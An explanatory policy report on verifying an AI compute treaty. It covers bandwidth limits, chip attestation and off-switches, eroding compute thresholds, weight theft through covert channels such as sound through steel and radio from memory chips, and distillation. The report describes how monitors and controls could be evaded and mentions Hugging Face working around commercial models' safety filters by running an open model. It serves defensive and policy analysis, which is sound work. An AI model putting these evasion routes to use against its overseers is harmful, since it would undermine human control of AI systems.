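Low-communication training makes this limit less effective. Each site that trained Covenant-72B, the large model trained over the internet in 2026, sent about 2 gigabytes after every 20 minutes of computing. Sending that much at the limit of 0.4 megabytes a second would take 83 minutes, which would slow the training considerably but not stop it. The limit might also have to be looser in practice. Cankaya and colleagues note that chat services commonly add about 200 bytes of formatting to every token. A limit that allowed for this would let a site send 2 gigabytes in less than two minutes.

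A group of 128 H100s could also train a model without exchanging any data with other groups. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer, but they would also be less useful for running large models.

Slow links would also interfere with some permitted work, since many scientific simulations need fast connections among large numbers of chips. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what link speed would prevent frontier training while still allowing such work.

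### Functions inside the chip or its enclosure

A chip could identify its own workload through attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, location or activity. The chip would sign a statement that it had run a particular program on particular data to produce a particular result. This requires secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software, and a signing key that the owner can't extract. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps the data hidden from whoever owns the machine.

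Nvidia's H100 already has versions of both features, which the company developed mainly to protect customers who rent chips in the cloud. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests without exposing confidential data. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs. According to Ansari, existing versions could not yet cover a job spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had said that a later generation would.

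Attestation could give inspectors the most precise evidence, because the chip has direct access to the code and data. But inspectors have to trust hardware that the other side owns and may have designed. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of Intel's and AMD's processors during 2024, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

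A simpler function would limit how much a chip can compute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout each new chip. Each circuit controls something the chip needs to work and keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A signed licence from an authority increases the allowance, and each operation reduces it. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip.

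Each security circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against attacks that measure or disturb the circuits. The licence also limits only the amount of computation, so a licence for a million operations could be used for either a weather forecast or a forbidden training run.

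A second processor enclosed with the AI chip could examine the work itself. The best-known proposal for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would put both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor would check the instructions and data going in and out and count operations, and it could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

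Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers expect that high physical security could take several years, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the checks would slow the chip.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

The best evidence of what a chip is computing is also what its owner most wants to protect. To repeat a training run, inspectors need the weights, code and training data, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. To check inference, they may need customers' private conversations. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium's enrichment without removing any, but an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole model.

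Even power measurements can reveal details of a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and, in some cases, their weights. A sensor precise enough to distinguish training from inference might therefore help a rival steal a model, so the model's owner would want to inspect the sensor and control what data leaves the building.

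Arms-control engineers faced a similar conflict when checking nuclear warheads without learning their design. Around 2000, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed detectors with information barriers, which hid the measurements and displayed only whether the object met agreed criteria. The sealed computer facility in the AI proposals works similarly. Baker and colleagues suggest the inspectors could supply and run the computers inside, while the operator controlled the room around them and everything that left it.

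If each check produces only a pass or a fail, 300 checks release 300 bits of information, or about 38 bytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so nobody could steal a useful part of it this way. But an operator that can read the tests in advance can prepare a job that passes while still breaking the rules, and one that can't read them will find it harder to confirm that they aren't collecting secrets.

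In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could show an inspector that a program produced a particular result without revealing the program's inputs. Producing such a proof for a large training run still takes far too much computation, so Cankaya's draft treats these proofs as a possible later replacement for the sealed facility.

Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. The less sensitive methods, such as classification and limits on links, reveal little about the owner's business but also tell an inspector less. They might be enough to verify an agreement that only limits the amount of training. But if an agreement prohibits training on data about biological weapons, for example, someone would have to examine the data.

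### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates the readiness of each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. A mechanism that requires R&D is plausible but has no working prototype. The table shows the ratings for the methods that reveal or restrict what chips compute.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workload classification, cooperative users | Currently deployable |
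| Workload classification, users who try to evade it | Near-term |
| Limits on links, using outside network equipment | Near-term |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative |
| Checking training by re-execution | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation by AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The ratings for classification were made before the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, which are evidence that the main ideas work. But each study used a single chip in a laboratory. A treaty would need results from many types of chip, and from tests against operators who have had months to develop new disguises. Ansari's list has no separate entry for network taps.

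Ansari also found that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. A company that wants to keep its cloud contracts may accept classification and billing records, but a government with its own chip designers could attack the hardware. Ansari thinks protection against such a government could be imperfect as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later, as a broken seal does at a nuclear plant.

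Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the long term, provided that inspectors know where the chips are and both sides can examine the monitoring devices for hidden functions and protect them from tampering. Keeping the margin of error small might also require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A weakness in any one part could undermine the rest, because a cheat would look for the easiest part to evade. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

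Any method that requires new chips also needs time to spread. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Inspectors enforcing an agreement signed in December 2026 would therefore have to do without on-chip counting until at least 2032 and rely on meters, cables and sealed rooms, which they can use with existing chips.

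## Better algorithms and the shrinking need for chips

Even a chip that reliably counted its own operations could not show how capable the resulting model was, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

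### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers express a gain in efficiency as a multiplier:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor.

The factor compares current methods with those of an earlier year. If methods have become 27 times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now produces as good a model as one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would have then.

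Laws and draft treaties set their thresholds in physical compute, so a fixed threshold allows better models every year. For a model that once took C FLOP to train,

compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^t,

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a threefold gain each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold, would take 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. That is below the level at which the MIRI draft treaty bans new models. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could do it in just under two years.

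The result depends heavily on the yearly gain, as the table shows for a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Years until 16 H100s could train it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 |

The threefold rate is an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. In Epoch AI's later *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

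### How researchers measure the gains

One way to measure efficiency is by how fast the training compute needed to reach a given test score falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using those that reached each score with less compute than any before them. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The later one, released seven and a half months after the other, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute.

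This method produces some absurd results because developers seldom disclose their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would rise 5^12-fold, or about 240 million times. The method also exaggerates progress when the first model to reach a score was trained wastefully. A reader made this objection to Scher's use of Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher left both out and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on familiar tests, which is harder to correct for.

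The other method is to take a large set of models and fit an equation linking their compute, release date and performance. Ho and colleagues reached the threefold figure this way. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and accepts an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the assumption could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

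Scher's figures describe catch-up, meaning how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the result is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a treaty meant to keep a known capability out of reach.

### Whether small training runs gain as much

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Even after adding other studies' estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

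They attribute the rest to inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They extended the trend to typical training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

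If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones, and limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. This would protect a treaty less than it seems to, because their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain applies to training runs of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in under four weeks. A run small enough to hide may therefore be large enough to get most of the benefit. The estimate is also extrapolated far beyond their experiments, none of which used more than about 10^18 FLOP.

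Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods 3.7 times. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below threefold a year, including their experiments' small scale and easy tests. They also warn that careful filtering of data may help large models less than small ones.

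### Distillation and reasoning

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Whoever trains the small model saves compute, but the 3 per cent figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but doesn't by itself take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from. A treaty that stopped large training runs would therefore limit what distillation could achieve, though developers could still learn from existing large models.

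Reinforcement learning has added another gain by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the pre-training compute. Reasoning models need more compute each time someone uses them, so part of the need for compute moves from training to inference. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that longer reasoning can add new abilities without any new training run, which a limit on training would not cover.

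### What falling prices show

The most recent figures measure the price of using AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

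This 13-fold fall can't be used as g in the formula for thresholds, because it measures the price of inference rather than training and includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, which leaves a fall of about ninefold from everything else. Some of that comes from competition, because companies can charge extra for a new capability only until rivals match it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It then used only models with public weights, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided out the hardware gains, which left about threefold a year from better algorithms.

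Buyers don't necessarily see such savings. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell.

### More developers catch up, but the largest still lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the developers with the most compute also improve and usually reach new capabilities first.

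The gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, the cost of matching a given model falls about 4.5-fold a year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $1.1 million after three years.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the largest developers and spread later. Governments could use the delay to prepare, perhaps with the help of those developers' models. The largest developers' lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits.

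If a treaty capped training compute, developers at the cap could no longer stay ahead by buying more chips, while everyone below it could keep catching up. The best permitted models would also keep improving, and Daley warns that a developer that obeyed the treaty might therefore eventually build what the cap was meant to prevent.

### A bomb has a physical minimum

Better centrifuges make enrichment cheaper, but a bomb requires the same amount of it. A few of the best American machines could replace thousands of early Pakistani ones, but they would still have to do the same separative work to produce the same 28 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

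Better bomb designs can reduce the amount of material a bomb needs. Compressing the metal to twice its normal density cuts the mass needed to sustain a chain reaction to a quarter. But compression becomes harder as the density rises, and if the piece of metal is too small, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue. Inspectors can therefore treat a few grams of uranium as harmless, whatever the bomb's design.

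Some minimum presumably exists for AI too, but nobody knows how much compute a model needs to design a pathogen or break into a power station, and there is no theory for calculating it. A state still needs uranium after it learns how to build a bomb, but better training methods reduce the number of chips an AI developer needs.

### How much compute research needs

An improvement in training can be a few lines of code. RMSNorm, a 2019 method for keeping the numbers inside a model at a manageable size, consists mostly of dropping a step from an earlier formula. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments for RMSNorm took 1.37 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about six hours. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same chips could do in under two hours.

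Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so testing them took almost no computation, though some needed many chips for a short time. Researchers limited to either eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2 could still have developed about half of the 36.

These figures leave out much of the work behind an invention. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which omit most failed attempts and often the later tests on larger models. Tests on larger models matter because promising ideas often fail in them. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. The catalogue also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

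Experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress. But the trend comes from researchers who had plenty of compute. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

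It is unclear whether extra researchers could make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in two ways in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers. In their main model, researchers could readily replace compute. In the other estimate, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers could replace hardly any compute, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

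### When AI agents do the research

The supply of researchers may grow quickly if AI agents can do the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress speed up by itself, with no increase in human researchers or training compute. Their condition is

a + (b × c) > 1,

where each letter is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

- a is the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of further improvements. It is usually well below 1 in other industries, because good ideas get harder to find.
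- b is the effect of efficiency on the capability of AI models.
- c is the effect of that capability on the pace of improvements.

They calculate that the condition holds if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, so progress is probably not yet sustaining itself. They find evidence that the effect is growing, but stress that both numbers are uncertain. A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the effect.

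This matters for a treaty because the calculation holds training compute fixed, as a cap would. If the condition were met, algorithms could improve faster and faster even if everyone obeyed the cap. Research agents also run on inference, which the MIRI draft allows for existing models. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running only inference without knowing that its agents were designing a better training method.

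### Lowering the thresholds

An agreement could lower its thresholds as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft lets its members change them. The EU AI Act also allows updates but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for making them automatically. One group of researchers has recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would make sense for a law aimed at the largest models of the day, but a treaty meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold instead.

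If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and its allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half. With a tenfold gain each year, the threshold would have to fall that far in two years, and the allowance in 14 months. The rules would then begin to cover ordinary workstations and gaming computers, whose owners have nothing to do with frontier AI.

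Inspectors could check compliance with a lower threshold by the same methods as before, but they would have to visit many more places. Choosing the threshold would be harder. Inspectors could train test models at the current threshold with the best published methods and measure what the models can do. Because a cheat might have better, unpublished methods, the tests would show only the least a cheat could achieve. Daley expects governments to fight over when a threshold has become obsolete, and opponents of an agreement to cite every advance as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

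### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow algorithmic improvement. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty's verification methods. They call these restrictions narrow, but acknowledge that the agreement as a whole would mean giving up some beneficial AI. Barnett likewise expects limits on research to delay benefits as well as risks, and thinks limits on compute would need legal restrictions alongside them.

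A ban on research would give inspectors very little to measure. They might notice a large experiment in a monitored data centre, but the experiments behind the transformer and RMSNorm were far too small to need approval under the MIRI draft. Even if they could read the code, inspectors would have to judge whether a change was meant to improve a medical image classifier or a frontier language model, and many changes would improve both.

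A halt in publications can be a clue to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under a research ban, however, scientists in countries that complied would stop publishing too, so a halt would not show which countries were cheating.

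Inspectors might detect a secret method if a finished model performed much better than its declared training compute could explain. They would need access to the model and reliable records of its training, and they would have to rule out distillation and tuning to the tests as explanations. A government that kept both the method and the model secret would avoid this check. The MIRI draft therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban.

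## Copied model weights and the failure of material accounting

Limits on chips and training runs apply only to making a model. Anyone who gets hold of the finished weights can skip the training run, and copying the file may take only minutes. Nuclear inspectors would expect stolen plutonium to show up as a loss in the site's accounts, but the same kind of accounts would not show that someone had copied a model.

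### Why stolen plutonium leaves a gap

At the end of each accounting period, a nuclear site calculates its material unaccounted for. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation, which in words is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store opens the year with 50 cans of 2 kilograms of plutonium each. The books show no receipts or shipments, but a thief empties four cans. The closing stock is then 92 kilograms, and

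100 + 0 − 0 − 92 = 8 kilograms,

which is one significant quantity.

The equation works because matter is conserved. Plutonium decays at a known rate, which accountants can correct for, but the amount in a closed store can't otherwise change. A thief can falsify the records or put dummies in the cans, but any plutonium taken will be missing from the store. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes this balance as the cornerstone of nuclear accounting, with seals and cameras as a complement.

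Now suppose a data centre holds one model, and a thief copies its weights. The original stays in place, so

1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 models.

According to the Department of Energy, the balance for items that can be counted one by one should be exactly zero, and any other result needs investigating. A thief who copied model weights would leave the balance at zero, even after making a thousand copies, so the accounts would give inspectors no reason to investigate. Checking again, which can correct a wrong count of chips, would not help because the count would already be right.

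A treaty could require developers to register every copy of a model, and inspectors could then check that each registered copy was where it should be. But an unregistered copy would leave no shortfall in the accounts, just as plutonium from a secret reactor would not. Making a secret copy takes only a blank drive, whereas a secret reactor needs uranium fuel and gives off heat.

### Watching the exits

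A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes. A portable drive that fits in a shirt pocket can hold either, whereas the uranium for one bomb weighs 28 kilograms. The drive also emits nothing that would distinguish it from a drive holding other data.

The file can leave even faster by cable. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre. At that speed, a terabyte takes 80 seconds.

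Since inspectors can't detect a copy by checking the stock, they could instead limit how fast data leaves the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines whether they could hold all hidden channels to a few kilobits a second. For a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, a leak of 5 kilobits a second would take

70 billion × 8 ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds,

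or about three and a half years. So inspectors don't have to block every leak, provided that the total stays very small compared with the file.

A determined state could build hidden transmitters into its own servers. MIRI collected laboratory results for several unusual ways of sending data, and the table shows how long each would take to move a model stored at one byte per weight.

| Route | Speed | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
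|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary data-centre link | 100 gigabits a second | 6 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Sound through 6 centimetres of steel | 17 megabits a second | 9 hours | 5 days |
| Radio signals from memory chips, through a concrete wall | 100 kilobits a second | 65 days | 2½ years |
| The leak MIRI would tolerate | 5 kilobits a second | 3½ years | 51 years |

MIRI proposes metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the power cables, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections. The jammers rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result in information theory that sets the maximum rate of any channel:

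maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

To limit a hidden radio that can use a 1-gigahertz range of frequencies to 1 kilobit a second, inspectors would have to keep its signal below about a millionth of the noise. They could raise the noise with a jammer and weaken the signal with a metal enclosure. MIRI estimates that this equipment would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster it protects. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI is less sure that inspectors could find the best-hidden devices, even by taking servers apart.

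Someone could also carry a drive out by hand, so the scheme needs guards, cameras and searches. A cheat could hide leaked data in ordinary traffic. A group of chips that produces 100,000 tokens a second sends out about 3.2 megabits of text a second, 640 times the leak MIRI would tolerate. This is one reason for the proposals to record all data-centre traffic for later checks.

Limits on how fast data can leave a facility protect large files much better than small ones. At 5 kilobits a second, about 20 gigabytes could leak in a year, enough for a model with 20 billion weights. A page of notes on a new training method could leak in a few seconds.

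MIRI expects the defenders to have the advantage because a state that wants to appear compliant loses if inspectors catch it even once. That advantage doesn't apply to an outside thief, because a developer that discovers the theft the next day still can't recover the copied weights.

Developers have already begun limiting outgoing data to guard against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic described these bandwidth limits among the measures protecting its models' weights, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the limits were meant to stop anyone from stealing a complete set of weights. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, said that the company expected "to get to the point" where limits were low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, so it evidently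 had not reached that point yet.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers give their weights away. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, anyone can download the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, used GLM-5.2 to analyse records of a break-in to its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. An attacker could run the model the same way, and no company could see or refuse the requests.

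The developer of an open model can't know how many copies exist, because anyone who downloads it can pass it on. Restricted releases have leaked too. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. An AI Frontiers essay points out that companies also have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. It argues that states will have less reason to accumulate restricted chips if open models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military uses.

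### How well developers guard their weights

The usual standard for judging the security of models that developers keep private is a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for model weights. It also lists 38 ways to attack a developer, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

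| Security level | What the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the leading developers still at roughly level 3 overall, which means they could not expect to stop a capable government. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to level 4. But level 4 calls for a limit on outgoing data built into hardware, and Anthropic enforces its limit in the network, where an intruder with enough access might be able to change it.

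In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart placed most frontier developers between levels 2 and 3 and said a few may be starting on level 4. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that current best practice falls short of level 5. Reaching it will take years, because it requires new buildings and hardware as well as better software.

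Several embarrassing incidents occurred in 2026, although none is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. In March Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) quoted a security executive, David Lindner, who thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies in the programme probably had access.

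The group could use Mythos Preview only through a connection that Anthropic could close. With a copy of the weights, the group could have kept using the model indefinitely. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) classifies the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", but a developer has to notice a theft before it can report one. The absence of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

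### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

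Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of carrying out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, gave much larger totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
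| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures come from a company that competes with all five and campaigns for tighter export controls. The US government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies said it significantly reduced the time and money these companies needed to train a frontier model.

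But some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

Training on so many answers takes surprisingly little computation. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 usable tokens, and the company trained an existing model with 70 billion weights on all of them. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this would take

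6 × 70 billion × 151 billion ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do that in under four months. The computation required is also below the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it too. This argument applies more convincingly to a company that wants to build a frontier model, because it also needs a strong model to start from and large amounts of reinforcement learning, than to someone who wants to improve a model that is already available for download.

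Distillation leaves more evidence than copying a file, because the distiller has to keep sending requests to the model's owner. Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods and other account records to trace the campaigns, in some cases to individual researchers. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. But companies can also buy saved answers from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, and those answers are text files that anyone can copy.

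The distilled model doesn't keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could contribute to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the original model's answers contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning skills carry over. If the distiller then publishes the new model's weights, everyone else gets those abilities.

### Why a leaked bomb design is less useful

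Governments have lived with leaked nuclear weapon designs for decades. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a bomb, and they produced a workable design in under three years. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network later sold Libya a complete bomb design. When Libya handed over the documents in early 2004, it had not made any weapon-grade uranium or built a bomb.

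Kemp blames Libya's failure on poor organisation, and the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She examines state and terrorist programmes and emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working together and can't simply copy from a document.

These cases are reassuring about leaked instructions, but model weights are a finished product. A description of how to train a model is the closer counterpart to a bomb design. A later RAND report found this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread among many people and documents. But someone who steals it still needs data, skilled engineers and thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

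Someone who steals the weights avoids all of that. The thief might still have to write software to run them, because a secret model may have an unusual design, but that is ordinary engineering. Open models generally come with software that already works.

### Chips for one copy and for a million

A copied model still needs chips to run, so supporters of chip controls can argue that stolen weights are of little use without hardware. The amount of hardware needed depends on what the thief wants to do.

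An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold a trillion weights at one byte each. Sixteen, the number the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would have 280 gigabytes left for the conversations in progress. A model with 70 billion weights fits on a single chip, with little room to spare.

By the rule of two operations per weight per token, a trillion-weight model needs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, 16 H100s could produce

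16 × 10^15 × 0.4 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 3,200 tokens a second,

or about 275 million a day. The table extends this to larger uses.

| Use of a trillion-weight model | Tokens a second | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, fully used | 3,200 | 16 | 19 kilowatts |
| 1,000 automated agents at 50 tokens a second each | 50,000 | 250 | 300 kilowatts |
| 10 million people at 10,000 tokens a day each | 1.2 million | 5,800 | 7 megawatts |
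| 1 million automated agents at 50 tokens a second each | 50 million | 250,000 | 300 megawatts |

The figures are rough. Chips often run below 40 per cent of their peak when generating text, and public services need spare capacity for busy hours, both of which would raise the number of chips needed. But many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which could reduce the number several times over.

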